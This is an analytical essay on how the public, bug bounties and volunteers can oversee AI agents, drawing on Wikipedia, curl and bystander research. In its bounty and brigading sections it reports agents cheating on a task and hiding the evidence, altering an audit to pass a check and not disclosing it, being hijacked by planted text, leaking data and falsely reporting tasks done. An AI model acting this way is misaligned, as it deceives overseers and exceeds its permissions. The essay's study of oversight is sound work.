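Beginners on Wikipedia show the same signs as hoaxers. Kumar and colleagues found that hoaxes tended to come from accounts registered for the purpose, while established users wrote most legitimate articles. They also found that real articles wrongly flagged as hoaxes looked even less like typical Wikipedia articles than the hoaxes did. Someone who doesn't yet know how to format a page is therefore at particular risk of being falsely accused.

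Stricter checks can do harm even when nobody makes an accusation. In *Accept, decline, postpone*, Schneider, Gelley and Halfaker (2014) found that reviewing articles before publication made newcomers to English Wikipedia less productive. A site that responds to agents by holding every new account's work for review would therefore probably lose some good human contributors, who might have become patrollers.

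Editors also often revert changes without explaining why. *Are anonymity-seekers just like everybody else?* examined edits made through Tor, a network that hides a user's location and that Wikipedia tries to block. In 57.3% of the reverts, the reverting editor left no summary. Editors may also have reverted good edits because they distrusted Tor users, according to the paper. Suspicion of AI could easily lead editors to revert good edits by people who write stiffly or in a second language. The warning that appears when someone pastes chatbot text is a gentler approach, because the writer can fix the problem before anyone else sees it.

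### What other sites can copy

Patrolling software is easier to get than people to do the patrolling. Like Wikipedia, the dormant German wiki DseWiki kept a public history and let a moderator delete pages, but it had almost no patrollers. Small sites are unlikely to recruit their own team. A shared group that watched many quiet wikis would be more realistic, since most of them get so few edits that one person could check dozens.

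Patrollers also need rules they can apply without knowing what a bot's operator wanted. On Wikipedia, a patroller can object to a bot simply because it is unapproved. On a site that welcomes automated accounts, a patroller would first have to work out which ones were misbehaving, and might need to see the operator's instructions to do it.

The hardest condition to reproduce is reversibility, because many of the things agents do have no earlier version to restore.

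| What the agent did | What someone can undo later | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Edited a wiki page | The edit | What readers believed or copied |
| Changed shared code | The change | Effects on anyone who already ran it |
| Sent an email | Usually nothing | The recipient has read it |
| Made a payment | Sometimes the transfer, if the bank cooperates | Any money already moved on |
| Leaked private data | The original post | Every copy |

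Removing a falsehood from Wikipedia does not remove it from works that have already repeated it. At least one nonfiction book listed the invented Aboriginal god "Jar'Edo Wens" as real before editors discovered the hoax in March 2015, and deleting the article did not correct the book.

With an email or a leak, most of the harm happens at once, so faster detection protects only the next victim. An agent that sends a damaging email every ten minutes will have sent six even if an alert volunteer stops it after an hour. Edit filters and bot approval are the parts of Wikipedia's system that could still help, because they act beforehand. But a stranger can't put a filter on someone else's outgoing email or bank account, so the operator or the service provider has to do it.

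## Can bounties pay strangers to find misbehavior?

Wikipedia's patrollers work for free, and many of the people who traced stray agents in 2026 did it in their spare time. Software companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws, through bug bounties. Similar bounties for reports of misbehaving agents might give strangers a reason to keep looking after the novelty wears off.

### How a bug bounty works

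A company first publishes the scope of its bounty, meaning the products and kinds of flaw it will pay for. It may also offer safe harbor, a promise not to take legal action against people who follow its rules while testing. A hunter who finds a flaw reports it privately, and the company's staff triage the report, checking whether the flaw is real and how urgent it is. If the report is valid, the company pays the hunter, fixes the flaw and usually publishes the details later. Google, for example, makes reports about its Chrome browser public 14 weeks after marking the bug as fixed.

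Curl is a free program that transfers data over the internet. According to its founder, Daniel Stenberg, someone at Anthropic reported a serious flaw in it on 15 September 2026, and curl's security team confirmed the flaw within hours. The team released the fix and the details on 14 October, 29 days after the report. The reporter earned no bounty because curl had stopped paying bounties by then.

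Keeping the flaw secret for four weeks protected curl's users, since attackers could otherwise have used it before a fix existed. Secrecy makes less sense when an agent is already misbehaving, because the agent can go on doing harm while the report is secret.

### Do more hunters find more flaws?

Bounties can pay strangers to find software flaws, according to *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016), which studied 35 programs on HackerOne, a platform that runs bounties for many organizations. The number of flaws found was roughly proportional to h^1.10, where h is the number of hunters, so a program with twice as many hunters would find about 2.14 times as many flaws. The proposed explanation is that each hunter finds the flaws that their particular skills and habits reveal, then gets stuck. A program may therefore gain more from recruiting new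 hunters than from keeping the ones it has.

I would discount the figure a little. The data come from rewards, so they probably leave out hunters who searched and found nothing. Having many easy flaws may also draw more hunters to a program.

Across the 35 programs, finds also became less frequent with time since launch, t, falling roughly as t^−0.4, so the tenth week would bring about 40% as many finds as the first. Later flaws pay more on average, but not enough to make up for the difficulty of finding them. For a hunter who stays with one program, the expected payoff changes as k^−0.45, where k is the number of flaws the hunter has found, and by the tenth find it has fallen to about 35% of its starting value. For a hunter who moves between programs, it changes as k^0.19 and has risen to about 155% by the tenth find.

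Bounty hunters appear to shift toward new programs. In the simplest of their statistical models, Maillart and colleagues found that each new program launched in a month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing program.

A bounty for misbehaving agents would probably attract a similar rush and then lose people to newer programs. That pattern suits a product launch, when most of the easy flaws are still there, but works poorly for a dormant wiki, which somebody needs to check regularly for years, usually finding nothing. Such a site may be better off with a few people willing to keep a watchlist.

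### From security flaws to AI behavior

In 2020, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* recommended that developers try bounties for bias and safety problems. It argued that outsiders had too little incentive to look for such problems and no formal process for reporting them. Twitter held an early bias bounty in 2021 for its photo-cropping software. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (2025) found only five bias bounty programs.

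Bounties for ordinary security flaws did better. OpenAI launched one in April 2023, and about a day later hunters had identified 14 flaws, with an average payment of $1,287.50 (Fortune, 2023). In November 2026 the company raised its rewards, and an exceptional finding can now earn up to $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses (Pogorelec, 2026). OpenAI also set aside bonuses for people who test newly launched features, which takes advantage of hunters' preference for new targets.

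OpenAI opened a separate safety bounty on 25 March 2026 for harmful behavior and abuse that don't count as security flaws. According to OpenAI (2026), it covers cases where an attacker uses text to take over a user's agent and make it do something harmful or leak information. It also covers agents that take forbidden actions at scale on OpenAI's own website, and other actions by its agents that could plausibly cause material harm. Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its rules, are out of scope, although OpenAI runs occasional private bounties for some of them. The top reward is $7,500, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, which is less than a twentieth of what an exceptional security flaw can earn.

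Contests can attract a much larger crowd for a short time. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one that ran on the online platform Gray Swan Arena from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Its sponsors included the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Almost 2,000 participants tried to make agents break their rules in 44 simulated workplaces. The agents ran on 22 models, and the organizers hid which model each agent used. More than 62,000 of about 1.8 million attempts succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly.

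The prizes totaled $171,800, or less than $3 per successful attempt. The organizers could handle so many entries because they wrote precise criteria for success in advance. AI systems judged the attempts first, and human experts were available for appeals that needed closer review. But everyone was trying to make the agents fail, so the results are weak evidence of how often agents misbehave when nobody is attacking them.

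### Paying for misbehavior itself

The research group Palisade ran the closest thing so far to a bounty for misbehavior from 5 August to 9 September 2025. In *Misalignment Bounty*, Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues (2025) report 295 submissions and nine winners, who received between $250 and $1,000 each and $3,750 in total.

Each entrant submitted a prompt and a self-contained computing environment. Palisade ran an agent in that environment, used a language model to search the logs for misbehavior, and then had people choose the winners. In the top entry, an agent told to solve a puzzle by hand wrote a program to do it, then tried to remove the evidence of its cheating. In another entry, an agent altered a financial audit so that it passed a check, and did not mention this when asked how it had done the work.

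Palisade wanted misbehavior that arose without contrived prompts, but in one winning entry the instructions threatened the agent with punishment if it failed, and a scripted character urged it to escape. Turtayev and colleagues acknowledge that entrants could refine their submissions until they met the criteria, and that this differs from finding unprompted misbehavior in real-world use. The judges also considered whether a case was likely to go viral, so a serious but boring fault would have been at a disadvantage.

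### Why agents in the open fit badly

Most bounties pay for a fault that engineers can reproduce. OpenAI's safety bounty, for instance, requires that text planted by an attacker can hijack an agent at least 50% of the time. This helps engineers find the cause, but a similar rule for all misbehavior would exclude rare cases, which can still add up. An agent that misbehaves once in 1,000 runs will do so about 10,000 times in 10 million runs. If q is the chance of misbehavior in one run, the number of runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once is

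n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q) ≈ 3 / q.

For this agent, n is about 3,000. Outsiders often can't try even once, because they don't have the agent's instructions or know which model it uses.

A bounty also needs an owner who is willing to pay. Neither TomWikiAssist's operator nor Anthropic had offered Wikipedia's reviewers anything for finding the agent. Under an older version of the rules for Google's open-source bounty, hunters who found a flaw in someone else's code had to report it to that code's owner first. Someone who finds an agent with no known operator can't follow such a rule.

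Even OpenAI's bounty might not have covered the agents on DseWiki. It applies to OpenAI's products, and those agents were apparently in training or testing. They were also posting on someone else's website. OpenAI could have accepted a report under its broad category of other harmful actions, but that would have been entirely its decision.

A company that runs a bounty on its own AI has a conflict of interest. It chooses the scope, judges the reports and can influence what the public learns, but the findings could also harm it. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* notes that companies may worry that a bounty implies an admission of bias or will damage their reputation. A bad enough finding could even require them to rebuild or withdraw a model.

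An independent fund could pay instead. Palisade rewarded people for finding misbehavior in other companies' models, and an outside project called the Internet Bug Bounty paid curl's rewards for years. But a fund would need stricter rules than an ordinary bounty, because it would be paying for something that people saw an agent do and might never see again. At a minimum, it could require that:

- the site's history or an independent archive shows that the trace existed before the hunter reported it;
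- the report identifies the rule the agent broke or the harm it did;
- the hunter discloses all contact with the agent, and only conduct that began before that contact counts;
- neither the hunter nor an associate was running the agent.

The rule about contact would have let the Swarmchasers volunteers claim bounties for the Tencent agents' earlier activity, but not for anything the agents did in response to the volunteers' hidden offer of help. The rule is fairly easy to apply if the trace has a reliable date.

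The rule against running the agent is much harder to enforce. Suppose the reward is $500 and a dishonest hunter can stage an incident for $5. If the fund detects a share d of staged incidents and simply refuses to pay for them, staging is profitable whenever

500 × (1 − d) > 5.

The fund would therefore have to detect more than 99% of staged incidents to make staging unprofitable. With a reward of $50, it would have to detect more than 90%. Small payments are safer, but they give honest hunters less reason to spend a week on a difficult case. A fund could pay a little for a confirmed trace and the rest once somebody identifies the operator. Most staged incidents would then earn little, but so would many genuine ones, since outsiders often can't identify an operator.

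Bounties would also encourage accusations. A false report about software mainly wastes its readers' time, but one about an agent may accuse a real person whose stiff writing was mistaken for an agent's, and who never agreed to take part.

### How reports overwhelmed curl

Software bounties are also having trouble, mainly because AI has made reports so easy to write. curl's bounty ran from April 2019 to 31 January 2026 and paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. Stenberg considers it a success, but the share of reports that identified real vulnerabilities fell from above 15% to below 5% in 2025. Some reports were obviously written by AI, and others came from people whom AI had probably misled.

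Suppose a project receives 500 reports and each takes 3 hours to check. That is 1,500 hours of work. If 5% of the reports are valid, the project finds 25 real flaws at a cost of 60 hours each. If 15% are valid, it finds 75 at a cost of 20 hours each. In general,

hours per valid report = hours per report / share of reports that are valid.

At $50 an hour, 60 hours of checking costs $3,000. The average curl bounty was about $1,150, so checking can cost more than the bounty.

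Other programs have struggled too. HackerOne paused the Internet Bug Bounty because AI-assisted reports were arriving faster than projects could handle them, according to Privacy Guides' *HackerOne Pauses Internet Bug Bounty* (2026). On 1 October, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source bounty, saying that the "vast majority" of the automated submissions were invalid, according to Markovic's *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (2026). The problem was less widespread in 2025. HackerOne's figures showed that reports to curl rose sharply while reports to comparable programs, such as Ruby and Rails, stayed flat or fell slightly. Stenberg suspects that money was a large part of the cause but doesn't know why curl suffered more than other programs that paid.

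Money seems to have been only part of the reason people sent reports to curl. After the project stopped paying, reports fell substantially at first, but by May 2026 it was getting more than one a day, about double the 2025 rate, and the reports were much better. AI tools had improved in the meantime, and curl had twice changed where it accepted reports, so nobody can isolate the effect of ending the bounty.

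Better reports did not make the work easier. Stenberg (2026) reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the curl team confirmed five of the 45 findings from Anthropic's AI scanner as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. That 11% rate of confirmed vulnerabilities was below the average for reports that year, so the share of valid reports had recovered from its low in 2025. But each valid report also requires a fix, tests and a public explanation. Stenberg was spending almost all his working time on reports, and his wife began to worry about his hours.

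The maintainers then refused all vulnerability reports in July. Stenberg judged the break a great success and, when it ended, knew of no serious incident it had caused. A month's break would do more harm in a program that watches live agents, because agents can do most of their activity in that time. The agents on DseWiki did nearly all their posting in about a month.

### Deposits, reputation and automated checks

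One remedy is to make people pay a deposit that they lose if their report is invalid. Suppose a valid report earns $500 and the deposit is D dollars. Ignoring the time it takes to write a report, a hunter who has a probability p of being right gains on average

500p − D(1 − p).

With no deposit, the expected payoff is positive however small p is, so even a report with almost no chance of success is worth sending. With a $50 deposit, it is positive only if p is above about 9%. That would deter people who know they are guessing, but not people who trust a mistaken AI system. A deposit also has the drawbacks that led Stenberg to reject a simple reporting fee: international payments and disputed charges would create more work, and some people with genuine findings would stay away.

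Reputation systems give people a reason to care about their next report. OpenAI now has a five-tier loyalty program with bigger bonuses at higher tiers. GitHub split its bounty into a public and a private program in July 2026 after a flood of AI-generated reports (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). But punishing bad reporters is difficult when they can easily create a new identity. LWN reports that people whom curl banned could open another account the next day. The curl project also asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports.

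Relying on reputation also makes it harder for newcomers to get their reports considered. If Maillart and colleagues are right that each hunter soon runs out of flaws to find, a program that relies mainly on its regulars will miss flaws that newcomers would have noticed.

Automated checks look more promising because they test the report, regardless of who sent it. A check might run a hunter's demonstration of a flaw and reject the report if the demonstration fails. The table continues the example of 500 reports, with 3 hours of work for each report that passes the check.

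| Situation | Reports people must read | Valid reports among them | Hours per valid report |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 500 | 25 | 60 |
| The check rejects 80% of invalid reports | 120 | 25 | 14 |
| It also rejects 20% of valid reports | 115 | 20 | 17 |
| It rejects 80% of invalid reports, but ten times as many arrive | 975 | 25 | 117 |

A check can therefore save most of the work and still fail if bad reports become easy enough to produce. Something like this may have happened at Google. In March 2026, Google began requiring stronger proof for some reports to its open-source bounty, such as a reproduction with its automated testing tool, according to CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026). By October, it had stopped accepting most of those reports anyway.

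For reports about agents, software could quickly and cheaply confirm that a page exists, that an archive holds a copy and that the dates are consistent. It couldn't easily establish whether the operator had permission for what the agent did, so people would still have to do the most difficult part of triage.

curl has begun to ask the public to help with that part. Since 26 October 2026 it has handled reports of minor vulnerabilities in the open, where anyone can comment on whether a flaw is real and how serious it is. Stenberg admits that this won't reduce the work per report, and that attackers will have slightly longer to exploit these flaws. He hopes that more people will share the work. With misbehaving agents, the traces are usually public already, so open triage would give away less. It would still be wise to keep the name of a suspected operator private until someone has checked it.

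### Reporting without a reward

Outsiders can report a problem even if nobody pays them. Security researchers have long disagreed about whether to publish a flaw right away to force the owner to deal with it (full disclosure) or to give the owner time to fix it first (responsible disclosure). If an agent is still active, the reporter could reasonably tell the affected site at once and publish the details later, when they no longer help anyone copy the behavior.

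Reporters first have to know where to send a report. OpenAI can pass reports between its safety and security teams, so one sent to the wrong team can still reach the right one. This doesn't help when the agent belongs to another company or the reporter can't identify its owner. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* suggests exploring third-party platforms that could mediate fairly between bounty hunters and the organizations that own AI systems. Such a platform could also accept reports about agents with unknown owners, check the evidence once and contact every developer or cloud company that might be responsible.

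Legal protection would be harder to arrange. A developer can promise not to sue people who test its own systems, but it can't make that promise for anyone else. OpenAI's safety bounty requires researchers who test agents' connections to certain outside tools to obey the terms of any third party involved. Someone who only reads public pages runs less risk than someone who probes a system, but may still fear a lawsuit from an operator they name.

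Reporters also need a way to appeal when the owner rejects a report. In February 2026, someone appealed curl's rejection of their report to MITRE, an organization that helps run the main public catalog of software vulnerabilities. The curl team explained its reasoning three times before MITRE agreed with it on 24 June. The process was slow for a flaw that the team had fixed the previous December, but MITRE, rather than curl, made the final decision.

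## Does a larger crowd make it more likely that someone acts?

Suppose that each of n people has the same chance p of noticing a misbehaving agent, and that whether one person notices has no bearing on whether the others do. The chance that they all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one person notices is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each person independently has a 1% chance of noticing a problem, the chance that at least one person notices is 63% in a group of 100 and 98% in a group of 400. This is the most hopeful argument for relying on the public, because none of these people needs to be skilled or diligent.

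The n in the formula is the number of people who look at a particular page, which is usually far smaller than the number who could. If 400 people spread evenly over 40 websites, each site gets ten, and the chance of noticing an agent on any one site is about 10%.

People also tend to miss the same things. Suppose half of all traces are odd enough that each person has a 2% chance of noticing any one of them, and the other half look so ordinary that nobody notices them. The average chance is still 1%, but 400 people now have a 50% chance of noticing a given trace instead of 98%, and adding more people who miss the same traces can't raise it. The few Wikipedia hoaxes that got past patrollers on the first day probably looked ordinary. A few people who know different things may therefore be more useful than hundreds who check for the same signs.

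### From noticing to acting

The psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley proposed that to act, a bystander must notice an event, interpret it as an emergency and accept responsibility for doing something, according to EBSCO's *Bystander intervention and social psychology*. The moderator who cleaned up DseWiki noticed the agents' posts and took responsibility for dealing with them, but interpreted them as spam.

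If a person who notices an agent acts with probability a, the chance that somebody acts is

1 − (1 − pa)ⁿ.

With p at 1% and a at 10%, the chance that anyone in a crowd of 400 acts is only 33%, and reaching 98% would take about 4,000 people. That assumes a stays the same as the crowd grows. If a halves every time the crowd doubles, the chance stays at about 33% however many people join. So a larger crowd helps only if each person's willingness to act falls more slowly than the number of people rises.

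### What bystanders do

In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) tested whether each person becomes less willing to act as the crowd grows. New York University students sat alone in separate rooms and discussed their personal problems over an intercom. Each student heard only recordings of the other participants. One recorded participant mentioned being prone to seizures, and later became incoherent, asked for help and began to choke. The students could not find out what the other listeners were doing. The researchers timed how long each student took to leave the room and report the seizure.

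The last column of the table shows an estimate of how often at least one person in a real group of that size would have reported, calculated by applying the formula above to the students' reporting rates, as Darley and Latané suggest.

| Witnesses, including the student | Students who reported before the fit ended | Response time | Estimated chance of at least one report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
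| 2 | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
| 5 | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

The extra witnesses almost exactly made up for each witness's lower willingness to help, but not at the start. After 45 seconds, about half of the lone witnesses had helped, compared with none of the students who believed there were five witnesses. The samples were small, and the 31% represents 4 of 13 students.

The students who stayed in their rooms were not indifferent. Many had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right. Afterwards, 26 of 65 students said they hadn't known exactly what was happening, and 20 said they had suspected the emergency was fake. People who come across an agent have the same doubts. Wikipedia's editors, for example, wondered whether TomWikiAssist was a prank.

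Later research confirmed that individuals help less when others are present. In *The Bystander-Effect*, Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants and found that helping fell by about a third of a standard deviation. The effect was weaker when the situation seemed dangerous and when the bystanders knew one another, but not when the others were present only virtually, as they are on a website.

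Danger can greatly weaken the bystander effect. In an earlier experiment by Fischer, described in The Psychologist, participants saw a man become violent toward a woman. When he was small and thin, 50% of participants who were alone went to help, compared with 6% of those who had company. When he was large and brutish, the figures were 44% and 40%. Most misbehavior by agents looks much less alarming than either man. A page of links on an old wiki alarms nobody, so the stronger effect seems more likely there.

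Evidence from real street conflicts is more encouraging. *Would I be Helped?*, by Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, analyzed security camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster in England. At least one bystander intervened in 91% of them, for example by gesturing for calm or pulling an aggressor away. On average, 16 bystanders were present and nearly four of them intervened. Each additional bystander multiplied the odds of an intervention by 1.1, so ten more would raise a 50% chance of intervention to about 72%.

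The footage is consistent with the laboratory results, because it shows whether anyone helped, not whether each person became less willing. But it suggests that in a street fight, the number of people more than makes up for any reluctance. The bystanders could see the fight, see whether anyone had stepped in, and intervene on the spot. Conditions on Wikipedia are fairly similar. A person who emails a developer about an agent is more like the student on the intercom, because nobody else can tell that the email was sent.

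### Shared duties at work

*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) is the closest experiment to watching an AI agent. Participants had to cross-check an automated system while doing other tasks. Those who shared the checking with a partner and expected only the team's result to count each made fewer checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the two partners together did no better than one person. When partners expected feedback on their own performance, they checked about as carefully as people working alone, and the pair did better than one person.

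Two hypothetical people who each catch 80% of failures should together catch 96% if their misses are unrelated. If sharing the job lowers each person's rate by a quarter, to 60%, the pair catches 84%, so adding the second person gains 4 percentage points instead of 16.

Software companies face the same problem when a programmer asks a whole team to review a change to the code. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (Rigby, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomized trial at Meta with about 12,500 programmers. The trial compared changes assigned only to a team with changes for which the software also named one suitable reviewer. Naming a reviewer cut the time a change spent in review by 11.6%, while the time reviewers spent working on each change stayed about the same.

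Code review for Mozilla's Firefox browser was about as fast when requests went to a group as when they went to an individual, according to *Group versus Individual Review Requests* (Kucera, Feitosa and colleagues, 2026), which examined about 66,000 changes. Group requests were also associated with fewer regressions, which are changes that break something that used to work. Developers thought group requests spread the work more evenly and helped train new reviewers.

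Meta's result is stronger evidence of causation because Meta randomly chose which changes got a named reviewer. At Mozilla, programmers or automatic rules decided which changes went to groups, so those changes may have differed from the rest in ways the analysis missed. The two findings are compatible, because Meta kept the team when it added a named reviewer, and each Mozilla group is a team responsible for a defined part of Firefox. Both companies assigned reviews to particular people or teams, whereas most small websites leave them to whoever happens to visit.

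### The volunteer's dilemma

Bystanders may also hold back for a rational reason. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) describes a game that can produce the same result as diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each witness to do less because others are also watching. In the game, one person's action is enough to help everyone. Whoever acts loses c, and every member of the group gains b, which is larger than c.

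Someone who acts ends up with b − c. Someone who abstains gets b, unless all the others abstain too. If each person abstains with probability q, abstaining is worth b(1 − qⁿ⁻¹) on average. In the equilibrium where everyone behaves alike and nobody can gain by changing, acting and abstaining must be worth the same:

b − c = b(1 − qⁿ⁻¹).

Solving this gives the chance that each person abstains, and raising it to the power n gives the chance that nobody acts:

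q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1))

chance that nobody acts = (c/b)^(n/(n−1)).

The table shows what happens when acting costs a fifth of the benefit.

| People | Chance that each one acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |
| 100 | 1.6% | 20% |

A person alone would always act, since b is larger than c. Adding people makes it more likely that no one acts, although that probability can't rise above c/b, which is 20% here.

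In experiments, large groups do much better than the theory predicts. *Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2018) reports an experiment in which 648 people in Amsterdam and Valencia played the game once, in groups of 3, 15, 39 or about 100. Everyone in a group received €10 if anyone in it volunteered, and volunteering cost €5 or €8. The theory predicts no volunteer in 48% of groups of 15 at the lower cost and 79% at the higher, but all 16 groups of 15 or more had at least one. Only 67% of the groups of three had a volunteer at the lower cost, and 41% at the higher.

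Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, likewise found that individuals volunteered less in larger groups, but that larger groups were more likely to include at least one volunteer. They also found large differences between individuals, which the simple game leaves out.

Some people want to be the one who helps. In *Let Me, or Let George?*, Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017) gave $10 to all but one member of a group, and let those with money volunteer to give up some of it to help the person without. Only the first volunteer would pay. Between 15% and 36% of participants chose to volunteer at the first possible moment, depending on the cost and on whether the group would learn who had paid. Bergstrom and colleagues argue that such people explain the success of projects like Wikipedia and Linux. If 15% of people are like this, a group of 20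 has a 96% chance of containing at least one.

That share would be much lower for tracing an agent, which can take days, while giving up a few dollars takes seconds. If only one person in 1,000 is keen enough to do it, a crowd of 1,000 has a 63% chance of including such a person. The volunteers who traced OpenAI's agents were keen, but the rest of the public may now expect too much of them.

*Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma* (Guha, 2020) shows how that could backfire. In its model, some cautious people always act because they assume nobody else will, and everyone else takes their presence into account. In one example, acting costs a tenth of the benefit, and six people expect 20% of people to be cautious when only 10% are. The others all leave it to the cautious ones, and nobody acts 40% of the time, compared with about 6% in the standard game. Radio listeners who heard about the Swarmchasers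 volunteers in October 2026 could make the same mistake and ignore something odd on a small wiki because they assume somebody is watching it.

Diekmann's game fits agent oversight best when a few people have seen the same problem, any one of them could deal with it, and none can tell whether another has. Three part-time administrators of a quiet forum might be in that position. The game fits Wikipedia less well, because editors can see one another's actions and many enjoy the work. It also doesn't cover tasks that need many people, such as rating a crowd note.

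In other cases there is no dilemma because c is larger than b for everyone. A stranger who finds an agent on an abandoned wiki gains almost nothing from reporting it, and would probably be no more likely to report it if nobody else were around. Making the report easier will help more than reminding that person of their responsibility.

Large crowds can also produce too much action. At the lower cost, 21% of Kopányi-Peuker's group of about 100 volunteered, so about 20 people paid when one would have been enough. When volunteers send reports, duplicates also take up the recipient's time, and projects like curl had more reports than they could handle.

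### When institutions wait for one another

A developer may assume that operators supervise their own agents. An operator may assume that websites will block anything harmful, and a website's owner may assume that the developer tested the model properly. All three may expect the public to complain if something goes wrong. Each assumption is understandable, but together they can leave an agent with nobody watching it.

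Organizations that guard dangerous places have argued for years about whether adding guards improves security. *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* warns that adding security forces at nuclear sites can increase the risks they are meant to reduce. Bunn, in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, replies that such arguments show only that the size of a guard force needs careful thought, not that more guards would bring no substantial benefit.

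Bunn's point also holds for agents, at least in theory. Suppose the developer, the operator, the website and the public each miss 30% of incidents, independently of one another. Together they would miss only 0.8%. If each relaxed because of the others and missed 60%, together they would miss 13%, which is still less than the 30% that one careful party would miss. The four together would do worse than that party only if each missed more than 74%.

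In practice, the four are not independent or interchangeable. They may all rely on the same clue, such as an agent announcing what it is, and then they would all miss an agent that doesn't. Each can also see things that the others can't. Only the Wikimedia Foundation could see the data requests from OpenAI's agents, so editors could not have noticed them, however many were paying attention. The volunteer's dilemma assumes that any member of the group can do the job, but institutions often can't do one another's jobs.

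Responsibility can also fall on the person least able to act on it. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) studied how scientists in a computational biology laboratory supervise AI agents. They argue that to oversee a system effectively, people must understand it, see what it does, control it, and be able to intervene in time. Companies often rely on the user to keep the system safe without providing these conditions, so the user becomes a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a failure that others helped cause. Passi and Singh want the companies that build agents and the organizations that deploy them to share the responsibility.

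A member of the public is worse placed than those scientists, who could at least choose the agent's task and read its logs.

### Do volunteers let developers off the hook?

Developers may welcome public scrutiny for the wrong reason, which is that volunteers do monitoring the developers would otherwise have to pay for. A developer could cut back on its own checks, wait for outsiders to find problems, and then praise them for doing so. If the volunteers missed something, the developer could excuse its own failure by pointing out that everyone else had missed it too.

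Public scrutiny can strengthen or weaken a developer's incentive to look for problems with its own agents, depending on who is harmed. When an agent clutters up a stranger's wiki and nobody notices, most of the harm falls on the wiki's owner and the developer loses little. If volunteers find the agent and publish what it did, the developer faces embarrassing questions, so it has more reason to find the problem first. But when the fault mainly hurts the developer, for example by spoiling its test results, a free warning from volunteers saves it money and gives it less reason to pay for its own monitoring.

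The events of 2026 also give little reason to think that developers would do more if the public did less. Few outsiders were looking for stray agents that summer, yet OpenAI kept quiet about the German wiki for weeks, according to Reuters' sources. One case can't show how developers behave in general.

The objection is a good reason to define a developer's duties without reference to the public. A rule could require a developer to monitor its agents' activity on outside websites and to record when it first detected each incident. If volunteers detected an incident first, the rule would treat that as a failure of the developer's monitoring, not as proof that the overall system worked.

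### Names, rotas and cheaper reports

Making reports easier to file helps even if the crowd stays the same size. In the volunteer's dilemma, the chance that nobody in a very large group acts approaches c/b, where c is the effort of acting and b is the benefit each person gets if someone acts. Cutting the effort from 20% of the benefit to 5% therefore cuts that chance from about 20% to about 5%. A website could do this with a button beside each edit that attaches the page history and sends the report to one address, so that the reader doesn't have to work out who should get it. The website should collect the evidence automatically. A form that asked for no evidence would be even quicker to fill in, but the people who triage the reports would have to find the evidence themselves.

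Reports should be visible to other potential reporters where that is safe. A short notice that someone is checking a suspicious account would save other people from repeating the work. It could also discourage them from helping, so it should show the checker's username and expire after, say, a day if nothing has happened.

Public thanks may bring in a few more people. In the experiment by Bergstrom and colleagues, telling the group who had paid raised the share of people who volunteered immediately from 22% to 36% when helping cost $1. When it cost $4, the share rose only from 15% to 19%, which could be due to chance. Recognition therefore looks more promising for quick reports than for long investigations.

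A site that needs regular checks is better served by a rota than by volunteers who each decide when to visit. Suppose that 20 people care about a quiet wiki, and each independently checks it on 5% of days. They make one visit a day on average, but some visits fall on the same day, so nobody comes on 36% of days. If they take turns instead, with one person assigned to each day, and each person forgets one turn in five, nobody comes on only 20% of days, even though the average falls to 0.8 visits a day.

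A rota also shows who missed a turn, much as individual feedback did in the monitoring experiment. But volunteers can quit, and a named person may become a target for an angry operator. Mozilla's practice suggests having a group support the named person, so that others can learn the work and take over. Passi and Singh recommend assigning oversight only to people who have the time, training and authority to act on what they find, and few volunteers have all three. The website or the developer should therefore pay someone to make sure the check happens each day, and to do it if the volunteer doesn't turn up.

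## How can brigading and manipulation corrupt public oversight?

Votes, flags and reports are useful only if the people sending them are honest and make up their own minds. In brigading, a coordinated group floods a site with votes, flags or posts to force an outcome. In a sybil attack, one party uses many fake accounts to pass for many independent people. People can use these tactics against agents or each other, and agents have begun to use some of them too.

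### When people provoke agents

On 23 March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that talked to strangers on Twitter, and withdrew it within a day. Users had discovered that Tay would repeat whatever they told it to, and some worked together to make it post racist messages. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack but accepted responsibility for not foreseeing it. Someone who saw only a screenshot of a message couldn't tell whether Tay had composed it or repeated it on request.

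Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X, posted antisemitic messages in July 2025 and, according to the journal Digital Hate Review, briefly called itself "MechaHitler". xAI said a system change had made Grok echo users' extremist posts. Users supplied some of the extremism, but xAI had made Grok unusually likely to copy it, so the developer deserves more of the blame than in Tay's case.

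*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week test in February 2026 in which twenty AI researchers talked to six OpenClaw agents and deliberately provoked them, trying to break them. The agents had email accounts, lasting memory, access to Discord and control of isolated virtual machines. The researchers found at least ten significant security breaches. Agents obeyed people who didn't own them, disclosed sensitive information and took destructive actions on their own machines. Some reported finishing tasks they hadn't finished.

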